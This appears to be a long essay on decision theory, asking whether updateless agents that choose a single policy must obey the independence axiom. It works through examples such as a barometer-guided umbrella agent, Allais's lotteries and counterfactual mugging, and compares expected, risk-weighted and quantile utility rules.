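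Garrabrant's claim about arguments for utility holds up better. It fits the money pumps, as well as Hammond's derivation and the succession theorem, both of which require the agent to ignore branches that can no longer happen. A harder test is a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein, which *On The Independence Axiom* discusses at length. Fallenstein imagined a genie that looks through every possible lookup table of what to do in every conceivable situation and picks the best one for someone. Although the genie chooses a policy only once, Fallenstein concluded that its preferences must satisfy independence. Her reason is that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other result would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better.

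*On The Independence Axiom* accepts this argument within its setting but rejects the setting because real agents live in time. This concedes too much, because even a genie outside time can rank lookup tables by their worst outcomes. Surveying all the tables at once doesn't require it to take averages. Fallenstein's argument depends on how a plan would look after a result. If that means judging the plan by what can still happen, the argument assumes that the genie judges each branch independently of the others, which Garrabrant says such arguments always assume. If it means judging the whole plan by the prior, no result ever makes a plan look better or worse, so the principle doesn't limit the genie's preferences.

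Someone can still accept independence without appealing to later choices, because it seems obvious that prizes on tickets nobody draws shouldn't matter. Garrabrant's argument doesn't refute that intuition, but it does mean that the threat of loss or regret can't be used to support it.

### Whether one decision has anything to be consistent with

In the discussion that followed, Nesov gave a different reason for doubting that an updateless agent needs expected utility. A demand for consistency makes sense only if there are several decisions to compare, and an agent that chooses a single policy makes only one. Testing its consistency would mean asking what it would do if most of its policies suddenly became unavailable after it had settled its preferences, and it then took account of that fact, a situation it never faces.

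Another participant added that a fixed prior also fixes the probabilities the agent has to work with. Choosing a policy assigns an outcome to each possible world but doesn't change the probabilities of the worlds. In Yudkowsky's game, for example, the agent that has the coin in its prior can get 2A or 2B, but not 1A or 1B, which would require a world with no coin. It chooses 2B, and its preference for 1A over 1B never affects what it does, so its behaviour doesn't violate independence.

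This second point is partly wrong, because a ranking of policies can still be inconsistent by violating independence, as the barometer agent shows. Following the barometer differs from always carrying only after a steady reading, when the agent doesn't carry. Never carrying differs from defying the barometer in the same way. Independence therefore requires an agent that prefers following to always carrying to prefer never carrying to defying as well. The ranking "follow, always carry, defy, never carry" violates this requirement, even with the prior fixed and only four policies available.

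Nesov's point still holds, because the agent follows the barometer in either case. The inconsistency is between its third and fourth choices, and would affect its behaviour only if someone took away the first two. If the agent thinks this might happen, its prior should include the possibility, and "the first two are unavailable" becomes another observation for its policy to cover. The enlarged problem again has a single best policy. That policy may contain many choices from small sets of options, and an observer could record them all, but the agent may choose differently from the same options in different branches. An observer who interprets each choice as a preference between the lotteries available in that branch is already assuming that the branches are separate.

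The case for consistency is stronger for someone who designs or studies agents. A designer may run the same decision procedure with many priors, and it makes a separate decision for each. A procedure that treated similar problems in unrelated ways would be hard to understand or trust. Nesov thinks that any decision theory should include some kind of coherence, but that updateless choice lacks an account of it and expected utility updates when it shouldn't. In his view, neither idea is worked out well enough to refute the other.

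### What a single choice of policy reveals

Theorems of the kind Easwaran describes derive utilities from preferences, and a single choice provides very little information about preferences. It may still be possible to describe that choice as maximising expected utility, but too many utility functions would fit it.

Each policy's lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes of the umbrella problem. The four points form a parallelogram, with following and defying the barometer at opposite corners. Any point on the edge of a convex shape has a straight line through it that keeps the whole shape on one side, by the supporting hyperplane theorem. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the utilities, as in the proof about successors. But at a corner, the line can tilt without cutting into the shape, and every tilt gives different utilities.

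With the utility of staying dry without the umbrella set at 1 and that of getting wet at 0, the possibilities are these:

| Policy chosen | Utilities of carrying that make it best |
|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.83 or more |
| Follow the barometer | Between 0.25 and 0.83 |
| Never carry | 0.25 or less |
| Defy the barometer | None |

This agent was introduced with a utility of 0.7, but its choice to follow the barometer is equally consistent with 0.3 or 0.8. Its complete ranking of the four policies would narrow the range only to between 0.6 and 0.83. Even defying the barometer would maximise expected utility for an agent that would rather be wet than dry, so no choice in this problem could be evidence against the theory.

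An agent that looks only at the worst outcome always carries its umbrella. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice if it assigned carrying a utility of at least 0.83. With a better barometer, the overall probability of a steady reading followed by rain might be only 0.001, and that of a steady reading followed by dry weather 0.599. The agent would still always carry its umbrella, but the utility would now have to be at least 0.998. This lower bound rises towards 1 as the barometer improves, although the agent's attitude to umbrellas hasn't changed. The utilities therefore describe the agent's choice in each problem but don't measure anything about the agent that stays the same from one problem to the next.

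In some cases, no expected utility function can describe the agent's preferences. The mother in Machina's example strictly prefers tossing a coin for the treat to giving it to either child outright. If the outcomes record only who gets the treat, the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the other two options' utilities, so it can be the highest only if all three tie, which contradicts her strict preference.

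### How an agent could hold so large a ranking

A ranking of four policies is easy to store. But if the barometer can show a hundred different readings, even two actions give 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a million policies per second would take about 40 million billion years to check them all. If observations include everything the agent remembers, there are far more policies.

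In the discussion below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggested that an agent could ask what its creator would have put in a giant lookup table, given enough time to fill in the best response to every input, and then follow the relevant entry. The imagined creator would still need a ranking to fill in the table, even though the agent would not. Nesov replied that human preferences are too large for people to state explicitly, even if a computer could in principle hold them. In practice, the agent needs a rule that generates its comparisons from something much smaller.

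Expected utility is an excellent rule of this kind. It needs one number for each outcome, and in problems like this one the agent can treat the readings separately. For the hundred-reading barometer, the agent calculates 200 expected utilities, two for each reading. This reduction in computation is a better practical argument for expected utility than any money pump, because it applies even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

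But other rules are just as compact and use only an order of outcomes. The agent that looks at worst outcomes can also take the readings one at a time, checking for each whether leaving the umbrella behind could get it wet. That rule ignores how likely rain is. An agent could take probabilities into account by picking the policy that gives the best result it can be at least 90 per cent sure of reaching or exceeding. To find that policy, the agent takes each outcome in turn, chooses for every reading the action most likely to do at least that well, and adds up the chances. With three outcomes this takes at most 600 calculations. The rule covers all 2¹⁰⁰ policies and doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

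It ignores some differences between outcomes. If two policies both guarantee the same result with 90 per cent probability, the agent doesn't care whether the remaining 10 per cent brings a light shower or a flood. An agent that does care needs a rate at which it will trade a small probability of one outcome for a small probability of another. These rates may vary from one lottery to the next, but for an agent that maximises expected utility they are the same in every lottery.

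## Which further assumptions turn a ranking of policies into a cardinal utility?

A ranking of policies alone doesn't guarantee that the agent trades small chances of different outcomes at constant rates, so deriving a cardinal utility from it requires a further assumption. That assumption may concern how the agent combines results in different branches, how it treats random choices between policies, how its design behaves under other priors, or how it handles facts it can't work out before choosing.

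### Judging each branch separately

Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn of red, green and blue balls, and each of the agent's policies fixes how much money it gets for each colour. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that, when comparing two policies, the agent should ignore any colour on which they pay the same. Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, states this "sure-thing principle" more generally: only the states in which two bets differ can affect which one the agent prefers. The principle is the same as separability across branches, and it resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but doesn't mention probabilities.

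An agent that satisfies the principle can reveal the sizes of gaps without choosing among lotteries with known chances. Suppose blue always pays the same and the agent is indifferent between the two policies in each row:

| One policy | An equally good policy |
|---|---|
| $100 on red, $0 on green | $0 on red, $100 on green |
| $400 on red, $0 on green | $100 on red, $100 on green |
| $900 on red, $0 on green | $400 on red, $100 on green |

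In every row, extra money on red makes up for losing $100 on green, so the steps on red from $0 to $100, $100 to $400 and $400 to $900 are equally large for this agent. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each colour is, and separability ensures that the payment on blue makes no difference.

Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper first published in 1960, lists this kind of independence between the parts of a choice as one of three sources of cardinal utility. The other two involve chance, either in the objects of choice or in the act of choosing. In the form of Debreu's theorem that Wakker uses, the ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and separable, and at least three branches must matter to the agent. There is then a function for each branch such that the agent prefers whichever policy has the higher total:

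*V*(policy) = *v*₁(result on red) + *v*₂(result on green) + *v*₃(result on blue).

A theorist can add a different constant to each of the three functions, but can rescale them only by multiplying all three by the same positive number. Differences in value on the red branch can therefore be compared with one another and with differences on the green branch. Squaring positive totals would preserve the ranking of policies, but the squares would no longer be sums with one term for each branch.

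Two branches aren't enough because separability then requires little more than that a better result on either branch is an improvement. Suppose an agent scores a policy by adding its payments on red and green, then adding the smaller one again. More money on either colour always raises this score, so the agent satisfies separability, but its preferences give inconsistent measurements. Starting from $0 on both colours, four steps on red that are each worth $1 on green end at $1, $3, $5 and $7. Since $3 on green is worth the first two steps, two steps of that size should also end at $7, but they end at $9.

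Suppose there is a third colour, blue, and the agent adds all three payments and counts the smallest again. With nothing on blue, it prefers $10 on red and $0 on green to $4 on each, by 10 points to 8. With $10 on blue, it prefers $4 on each, by 22 points to 20. The payment on blue changes its preference between the same payments on red and green, so the agent violates separability. For problems with only two branches, theorists add the Thomsen–Blaschke condition, which requires that if a step on red makes up for a step on green, and the next step on red makes up for the next step on green, then the two steps on red together make up for the two on green. Wakker notes that if only one branch matters, the utility is merely ordinal.

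Vladimir Nesov made a similar point by counting, in a discussion with Wei Dai. In the example they discussed, two people each press one of three buttons, so there are nine possible combinations. An agent that may care about any combination as a whole needs nine numbers, whereas one that judges the two people's results separately needs only six, three for each person. Six numbers aren't enough for the vaccine problem, because the value of each person's vaccine depends on what the other gets.

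Any nine numbers in the right order can represent a ranking of the nine combinations. An additive representation is much more restrictive, because it uses only six numbers, one for each result in each branch, and their sums must reproduce the ranking. A theorist can set three of the six freely by choosing a zero for each branch and a common unit, and the other three describe the agent. With only three results per branch, a ranking usually confines those three numbers to a range, as the ranking of umbrella policies did for the utility of carrying. Debreu's continuity assumption supplies enough intermediate results to narrow each range to a single value.

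Even then the agent may not have a single utility function for money. Going from $0 to $100 might matter as much to it as going from $100 to $400 if red comes up, but not if green does. Wakker proves that a single utility function, with a weight for each branch, represents a continuous ranking exactly when comparisons of gaps between outcomes in one branch never contradict those in another. The weights, scaled to add up to one, serve as the agent's probabilities. Without this condition, the agent still has a cardinal scale, but if money on red counts for more, we can't tell whether the agent thinks red is more likely or has some special use for money when red comes up.

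Savage's theorem starts from preferences among bets and derives the agent's probabilities and a cardinal utility function. It needs several axioms besides the sure-thing principle, which together require infinitely many states so that the agent can make fine comparisons of how likely events are. The theorem also requires the agent to rank every assignment of results to states, including assignments that none of its policies could produce.

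As with independence, a stable agent needs separability only if it makes a new choice in each branch. An agent that carries out a whole policy can score each urn policy by its total payment plus its smallest payment, choose the one with the highest score, and have no reason to change how it decides.

### Separate results and separate actions

The branches of a problem can be separate in two ways. Results are separate if the agent's ranking of what happens in one branch doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Actions are separate if what the agent does in one branch affects only that branch. The first condition concerns the agent's preferences and the second concerns its environment, so both, either or neither can hold.

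| | Actions affect only their own branch | Actions affect other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Results are separate | The barometer agent maximises expected utility and can choose for each reading in turn | An expected utility maximiser facing counterfactual mugging must compare whole policies |
| Results are not separate | An agent with the common preferences in Yudkowsky's coin game must compare whole policies | An agent that looks at the worst outcome in counterfactual mugging must compare whole policies |

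In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent has to consider both sides of the coin in choosing its action, because paying on one side brings the prize on the other. It can still value the results on each side separately and add them up, weighted by probability, so the value of money on tails need not depend on how much the agent has on heads. *On The Independence Axiom* equates updating with the branch-by-branch evaluation in the independence axiom, which conflates how the agent chooses actions with how it values results.

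One reader of that essay objected that an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses a policy. The standard versions do, because they maximise expected utility by definition, but an agent can choose a policy without obeying independence. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), a sequel to the essay, separates how an agent scores a lottery from when it chooses a policy. It illustrates the difference with a mugging in which the agent risks $100 on a fair coin for the chance of a prize.

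| How the agent scores a policy | It pays if the prize is more than |
|---|---|
| Average money | $100 |
| Average logarithm of wealth, starting with $1,000 | $111.11 |
| Risk-weighted rule: worse result plus a quarter of the possible improvement | $300 |

All three agents are updateless, and for a prize of $250, two of them pay and the third refuses. The two that take averages satisfy independence, but the one that uses the risk-weighted rule, whose general form Lara Buchak defends, does not. So an agent can be updateless whether or not it satisfies independence.

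Inseparable actions make utilities harder to measure. Debreu's theorem requires a ranking of every combination of results, but in counterfactual mugging the agent can't both get the prize if the coin lands one way and keep its $100 if it lands the other. The available policies produce only some of the combinations, so a theorist has to fill in the rest by asking about choices the agent will never face.

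### Tossing a coin between policies

An agent can also randomise. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes a mixed policy, which uses one coin toss at the start to select a complete plan, from a behavioural policy, which uses a fresh toss at each choice. Mixed policies are lotteries with policies as prizes. If the agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each policy gets a utility that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

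For the barometer agent, following the barometer is the best policy and defying it is the worst. Suppose the agent is indifferent between always carrying its umbrella and a mixed policy that follows the barometer with probability 9/13 and defies it otherwise. If defying has a utility of 0 and following has a utility of 1, then always carrying has a utility of 9/13, or about 0.69.

This answer also reveals a utility for carrying the umbrella, provided the agent judges a mixed policy only by its overall chances. The mixture gives a chance of 4.9/13 of staying dry without the umbrella, 6/13 of carrying it and 2.1/13 of getting wet. With utilities of 1 for staying dry without it, *u* for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, indifference requires

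*u* = (4.9 + 6*u*)/13, so *u* = 0.7.

The ranking of the four unmixed policies showed only that *u* lies between 0.6 and 0.83. Adding mixtures to the ranking narrows this to a single value, but only because independence guarantees that other mixtures would give the same value.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual two-stage defence of independence, with a coin toss as the first stage. This defence treats the two sides of the coin as separate branches. But a mixed policy is an ordinary policy in a larger problem where the agent also observes the coin. Independence over mixtures is therefore separability applied to the coin, and an agent that rejects separability in general has no obvious reason to accept it for the coin.

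The agent may have no use for mixtures of policies except to answer a theorist's questions. An expected utility maximiser never does better by randomising if predictors respond only to the chances it gives each policy and its payoff is the average of the policies' payoffs, weighted by those chances. But an agent that violates independence can prefer a mixture to each of its parts, as Machina's mother does. If it is updateless, it chooses the best mixture, tosses the coin and follows the selected policy.

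Some decision problems involving predictors seem to require linear preferences over mixtures. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. An agent that decides on Damascus has evidence that Death is in Damascus, so it wants to go to Aleppo, and vice versa. It can sometimes escape this cycle by randomising in a way Death can't predict, with probabilities that make the two cities look equally good, so that it has no reason to revise its choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* points out that the usual proof of this relies on expected utility, under which any mixture of two equally good options is as good as either.

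The proof doesn't require full independence. "Betweenness", the weaker assumption that some theories of choice use instead, is enough. It requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as each of them. An agent that ranks policies needs even less. If Death always predicts an unrandomised choice correctly but can't predict a coin, choosing either city outright means certain death, while tossing a coin gives an even chance of survival. Any agent that prefers some chance of living to none will toss the coin.

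### One design under many priors

A company might sell the same decision program to towns with different climates. The program has one prior in each town, but its designers can compare its choices across all of them. Suppose the towns have no barometer, so the program must either always carry the umbrella or never carry it. If it never carries the umbrella in towns where the chance of rain is below 30 per cent and always carries it where the chance is higher, then carrying has a utility of 0.7 on the earlier scale, because going without has an expected utility of 0.7 when the chance of rain is exactly 30 per cent.

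But a single threshold doesn't show that the program maximises expected utility. Suppose a program uses the earlier rule and picks the best result it can be 90 per cent sure of. It leaves the umbrella behind when the chance of rain is at most 10 per cent, so its choices in these towns are almost exactly those of an expected utility maximiser that values carrying at 0.9.

Now suppose the chance of rain is 18 per cent, so the 90 per cent program carries the umbrella. In another town the weather is the same, but half the time the trip is cancelled and the owner stays at home, which is as good as staying dry without the umbrella. The chance of getting wet without an umbrella falls to 9 per cent, so the program leaves the umbrella behind. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice in both towns, because its choice makes no difference when the trip is cancelled.

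Designers could exclude programs like this by requiring preferences to persist when priors are mixed. If the program prefers one policy to another under one prior, and the two policies give identical results under a second prior, it must keep that preference under any mixture that gives the first prior some weight. Mixing priors mixes each policy's lotteries in the same proportions, so this requirement is the independence axiom restricted to the lotteries that the priors can produce. If the priors produce enough lotteries, and the design's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, the utilities are cardinal.

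A program can also maximise expected utility in each environment while using different utilities in different environments. Ergodicity economics, developed by Ole Peters and his collaborators, ranks gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. This means ranking by average wealth when gains and losses are additive, and by the average logarithm of wealth when they compound. Suppose an agent with $1,000 is offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. In the additive case it accepts, because it gains $2.50 on average. If the same percentages compound, it refuses, because one loss and one win multiply its wealth by 0.9 and 1.105, which leaves 99.45 per cent of it. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* concludes that maximising expected utility within each environment doesn't establish a single utility function across them.

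Reflective stability doesn't require an agent to choose consistently across priors it doesn't have. An agent that doesn't know which town its successor will work in can include that uncertainty in its own prior and give the successor a policy for both towns. If the agent's preferences violate independence, it will want the successor to know about the town where the successor isn't working, as the leader in the succession theorem wanted its successor to know about the coin. Consistency across priors matters when the successor can be told only the local climate, or when designers want to predict what a program will do somewhere new from what it did elsewhere. These are good reasons for a designer to build a program that satisfies independence, but they don't show that a program that violates it would want to change.

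### Uncertainty about what a policy leads to

So far, the agent has been able to work out the result of each policy in every branch, but a real agent often can't. Suppose a payment depends on whether some distant digit of pi is even, and the agent has to choose before it can calculate the digit. The digit is the same in every consistent possible world, so a prior over those worlds can't represent the agent's mathematical uncertainty.

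In Wei Dai's formulation of updateless choice, a vector lists how all the programs run. If an agent can't tell how each program will run, each policy gives it a lottery over these vectors. It then needs some way to compare the certainty of a middling vector with a gamble between a better one and a worse one. If its comparisons satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it has cardinal utilities for vectors.

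Dai used expected utility to handle mathematical uncertainty, but only as a placeholder. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he wrote that the problem is still open as far as he knows. His updateless decision theory therefore includes no argument that an agent must handle mathematical uncertainty with expected utility.

Even if an agent accepted expected utility here, that would not settle how it treats an ordinary coin. For example, it could score each vector by the smaller of the vector's balances on heads and tails, then average those scores over whether the digit is even or odd, which it considers equally likely.

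| Policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a fixed sum | $100 on heads and tails | $100 on heads and tails | 100 |
| Bet on the digit | $250 on heads and tails | $0 on heads and tails | 125 |
| Bet on the coin | $250 on heads, $0 on tails | $250 on heads, $0 on tails | 0 |

Both bets offer an even chance of $250. The agent takes the bet on the digit over the fixed sum but refuses the bet on the coin. It maximises expected utility over vectors, and the gaps between the vectors' scores matter, but no single utility function explains how it gambles for money.

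One could defend this difference. If the digit is odd, the world in which it is even is impossible, not merely unrealised, so it may seem especially strange for an agent to care what it would have received there. An updateless agent might reply that it must choose before it knows which case is impossible, just as it chooses before it knows how a coin will land.

Reflective stability is harder for this kind of agent to achieve. An updateless agent avoids the money pumps by choosing its policy before it learns anything, but choosing a policy takes calculation, and the agent can learn new mathematical facts from each calculation. It may favour one policy, work out another digit, and then favour a different policy. If its preferences among lotteries over vectors violate independence, it faces the same choice while reasoning that a resolute chooser faces in a decision tree. It can stick to a plan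 it made when it knew less, or it can follow its new preference, in which case it would want to bind itself in advance.

An agent that is uncertain about mathematics could treat the result of each calculation as an observation and choose a policy for how to think. But it would have to choose that policy by some simpler method, after already working out some mathematics. No published decision theory in this discussion specifies where such an agent should start. Mathematical uncertainty therefore leaves room for an argument from stability to expected utility, and is for now the most promising place to look for one. The argument would have to show that the agent can't stick to a plan for its own reasoning, not just that such a plan is hard to specify.

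### Fallenstein's lookup tables

Benja Fallenstein's 2012 argument is meant to show that a genie must satisfy independence even though it chooses only once, among complete lookup tables. If the argument succeeds, we don't need to assume separability, because anyone who evaluates plans sensibly will already have separable preferences.

Fallenstein starts with a being that offers you a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is also a 3 per cent chance that the being will have to leave, cancel the bet and send you a book instead. If you knew that the bet was going ahead, you would choose heads, and if you knew that it was cancelled, you wouldn't care which side you had chosen. She concludes that you should choose heads now.

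In the general form of the argument, the genie chooses between two actions, and the probability of some event doesn't depend on its choice. If the event happens, both actions lead to the same lottery, so the genie should prefer whichever action it would prefer if the event didn't happen. Fallenstein assumes that the genie could face this situation with any lotteries and any probability, which gives the full independence axiom.

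Fallenstein's example is a weak test of the independence axiom. A bet on heads offers the same chances as a bet on tails, with a larger prize for being right, so an agent that maximises almost any increasing score will choose heads, whether or not it satisfies independence. Yudkowsky's coin game is a real test. Heads corresponds to the cancelled bet in that game, and an agent with the common preferences will reject Fallenstein's conclusion.

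She supports the general principle by comparing attractiveness with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, a Bayesian should already think the hypothesis more likely, because its current probability is the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. The probability calculus doesn't imply that a plan's attractiveness is also an average. If attractiveness means expected utility, the comparison holds, but then the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

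Fallenstein has another reason to treat branches separately. She holds that a preference should give the genie a direction to steer the world, and that the probability of an outcome is not a feature of the world it could steer towards. Only one branch will be real, so the genie should care about what happens in that branch and consider the others only because it doesn't know which one that will be.

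This is a substantive reason to accept separability, and it doesn't depend on money pumps. It is weaker for agents like Dai's, which may care about many programs that all run or copies of a person who all exist. For these agents, how results are spread over branches can be a feature of the world. Even an agent that believes only one branch is real has to decide how much risk to take before it knows which branch that is. The genie that picks the table with the best worst outcome is cautious because it wants a good outcome and doesn't know what will happen, not because it wants any probability for its own sake.

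### Describing outcomes in more detail

Fallenstein considers a case like Machina's, in which a parent would rather toss a coin than choose which of two children gets a car. She asks whether the parent would be just as happy to decide by asking the children's old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, if each answer were equally likely. If not, the parent must care about more than each child's probability of getting the car. Like Gustafsson, Fallenstein therefore counts getting the car by a coin toss as a different outcome from getting it by the parent's choice, so the parent can prefer the coin without violating independence.

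The same method works for Allais's tickets. Thornley suggests that a person who draws the one losing ticket in lottery 1 may be especially disappointed, because the chance of getting nothing was only 1 per cent. Suppose the utility of $2,500 is 1, that of $2,400 is 0.96, and that of getting nothing in lottery 3 or 4 is 0. Lottery 3 then beats lottery 4 by 0.33 to 0.3264. Lottery 2 beats lottery 1 only if getting nothing in lottery 1 has a utility below −0.36, so the expected utility formula fits both choices only if the disappointment lowers utility by more than a third of the difference between $2,500 and getting nothing in lottery 3 or 4.

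The claim that disappointment explains Allais's choices can be tested. One reader of *On The Independence Axiom* proposed giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser what happened, so that nobody could be disappointed. Another replied that they would still make Allais's choices. That is only a guess about their own behaviour, and nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment, but the same result in an experiment would suggest that disappointment is the wrong explanation.

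A defender of independence could then redescribe the outcomes again, perhaps by including the fact that the chooser refused a sure gain for the charity. Without limits on redescription, no choice can count as a violation. A theorist can label every result with the policy that produced it, then assign a utility of 1 to each result of the chosen policy and 0 to all others. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this version of the axiom can't show that anyone has chosen badly. Its sequel calls for a rule, applied the same way to every problem, about which differences count.

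Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat an agent's entire history as an outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms then allow any ordering of histories, so an agent may have to consult its whole past to decide what to do next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness, the assumption that an agent in a given state compares possible futures in the same way however it got there. A theorist can then calculate the utility of any history from two numbers for each step, a reward and a factor that multiplies the value of everything that follows. Preferences can satisfy independence with or without memorylessness, but only memorylessness lets the theorist use preferences between some histories to infer preferences between others.

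Nesov's count shows that describing outcomes in more detail can leave an agent that ranks policies with only an ordinal utility. Suppose each result also includes what happened in the other branch. Three possible results in each of two branches then give nine outcomes. If the agent knows what each policy will do in both branches, every policy leads to one of these outcomes for certain. Any ranking then satisfies independence because no chance is involved, but the agent needs utilities only to put the nine outcomes in order. The gaps between the utilities matter again only if the agent is unsure which outcome a policy leads to, or if someone asks it to choose among lotteries over the outcomes.

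## If an agent gives up expected utility, does it also give up cardinal utility?

An agent that violates independence doesn't maximise expected utility, but its choices may still depend on the size of the gaps in utility between outcomes. We can test this by changing the numbers assigned to the outcomes, while keeping them in the same order, and checking whether any choice changes. If no such change ever affects a choice, ordinal utility is enough. Otherwise, the agent's rule uses more than the order.

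Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes and can either take the middle one for certain or toss a fair coin for the best or the worst. The worst outcome is numbered 0 and the best 10. The middle one can be numbered 4, 6 or 2 without changing the order.

| Rule | Score of the coin toss | Choice if the middle is 4 | If it is 6 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | Toss | Middle | Toss |
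| Risk-weighted expected utility | 2.5 | Middle | Middle | Toss |
| Worst outcome | 0 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Median outcome | 0 | Middle | Middle | Middle |

The first two rules fail the test. A single example can't prove that the other two always pass, but they do.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, goods that agents can't compare, and imprecise probabilities. Lara Buchak's response to risk aversion is the risk-weighted rule. It starts from another way of writing expected utility: take the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak replaces each chance *p* with a weight *r*(*p*), which rises from 0 to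 1 as *p* does. For outcomes *x*₁ to *xₙ*, listed from worst to best, the score is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(chance of *x*₂ or better) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(chance of *xₙ*) × [*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ*₋₁)].

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that Buchak's theory therefore permits every preference that expected utility theory permits, and many others, including the Allais preferences. The table above uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², so an even chance of an improvement has a weight of one quarter.

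The same function can produce the common choices among Allais's tickets. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $2,400 has 0.9 and $2,500 has 1.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, $0 on one | 0.924 | 0.893 |
| 2: $2,400 on every ticket | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3: $2,500 on 33 tickets, $0 on the rest | 0.330 | 0.109 |
| 4: $2,400 on 34 tickets, $0 on the rest | 0.306 | 0.104 |

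The risk-weighted agent prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1 and lottery 3 to lottery 4, so it violates independence. But if the utility of $2,400 rises from 0.9 to 0.96, lottery 4 scores 0.111 and beats lottery 3. The order of the prizes is the same, so to choose between the lotteries this agent needs to know how far apart the prizes are in utility.

A theorist can measure those gaps by the same method as in the urn problem, without knowing the risk function in advance. Suppose an agent faces a fair coin and is indifferent between the two gambles in each row:

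| One gamble | An equally good gamble |
|---|---|
| $130 on heads, $10 on tails | $100 on heads, $20 on tails |
| $160 on heads, $10 on tails | $130 on heads, $20 on tails |

Heads always pays more than tails, so it has the same weight in all four gambles. Whatever that weight is, the steps from $100 to $130 and from $130 to $160 are equal in utility, because both make up for the same loss on tails. If further questions show that utility rises in proportion to money, then $30 on heads counts as much as $10 on tails, so heads has a weight of one quarter. The answers then determine both the utilities and *r*(½).

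Buchak's general result has the same form as Savage's theorem. According to the review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an agent that meets her conditions has a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its unit and zero. This agent has given up expected utility but kept cardinal utility. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can. If he is right, these agents may not need a new theory, but the sizes of the differences between utilities matter in both theories.

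### Rules that use only the order

The rule of judging a lottery by its worst possible outcome is called maximin. Quantile rules are less extreme. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives them a full set of axioms and defines the score as

*Q*_τ = the smallest number *z* such that the chance of a utility of *z* or less is at least τ.

With τ = 0.5, this is the median. The coin toss has exactly a 50 per cent chance of a utility of 0 or less, so its median is 0. Under another convention, the median would be the upper of the two middle values, 10, and the agent would always choose the toss. That version passes the test too. Rostek defines the case τ = 0 separately so that it gives maximin, and τ = 1 gives the opposite rule, under which only the best outcome matters. The earlier rule of picking the best result the agent can be 90 per cent sure of is a quantile rule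 with τ = 0.1, except in how it treats exact ties.

Quantile rules pass because they score a lottery by the utility of one of its outcomes. The probabilities and the order of the outcomes determine which one, so changing the utilities without changing their order changes the score but not the outcome it comes from. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) states this property as *f*(*Q*_τ[X]) = *Q*_τ[*f*(X)] for any continuous, increasing function *f*. Averages don't have this property. The average of 0 and 10 is 5, whose square is 25, but the average of their squares is 50.

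A rule can ignore almost everything about probabilities and still fail the test. Scoring a lottery halfway between its worst and best outcomes takes into account only whether each probability is zero, yet this rule scores the coin toss at 5 and makes the same choices as expected utility in all three columns. Rostek notes that a rule based on only the worst outcome or only the best is ordinal, but one based on a weighted average of the two is not.

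*Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) proposed the quantile rule and a second ordinal rule, "utility mass", which maximises the chance of reaching some threshold. If the threshold is a particular outcome, changing the utility numbers without changing their order does not affect the choice. An agent following this rule also maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for every outcome that meets the threshold and 0 for the rest. This utility function has only one gap between levels, so there is no other gap to compare it with. An agent can therefore satisfy independence without needing the sizes of gaps between utilities, although it must treat all the outcomes on each side of the threshold as equally good.

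### What the order settles

Some choices don't depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The dominant lottery then has the higher expected utility under every numbering that respects the order. If neither lottery dominates and their chances differ, some numberings favour one and some favour the other. We can favour either lottery by finding an outcome it is more likely to reach or exceed, and making the step up to that outcome much larger than all the other steps.

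The order of the outcomes in the umbrella problem is dry without the umbrella, then carrying it, then wet.

| Policy | Chance of staying dry without the umbrella | Chance of that or carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0% | 100% |
| Follow the barometer | 50% | 90% |
| Defy the barometer | 10% | 70% |
| Never carry | 60% | 60% |

Following the barometer dominates defying it, but there is no dominance between any other pair of policies. The order of outcomes therefore rules out defying the barometer but doesn't determine which of the other three policies is best. *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) runs into the same problem with a ranking that stays the same under order-preserving changes in utility but can't compare every pair of lotteries. The paper then considers ranking lotteries by their medians, which gives a complete ranking.

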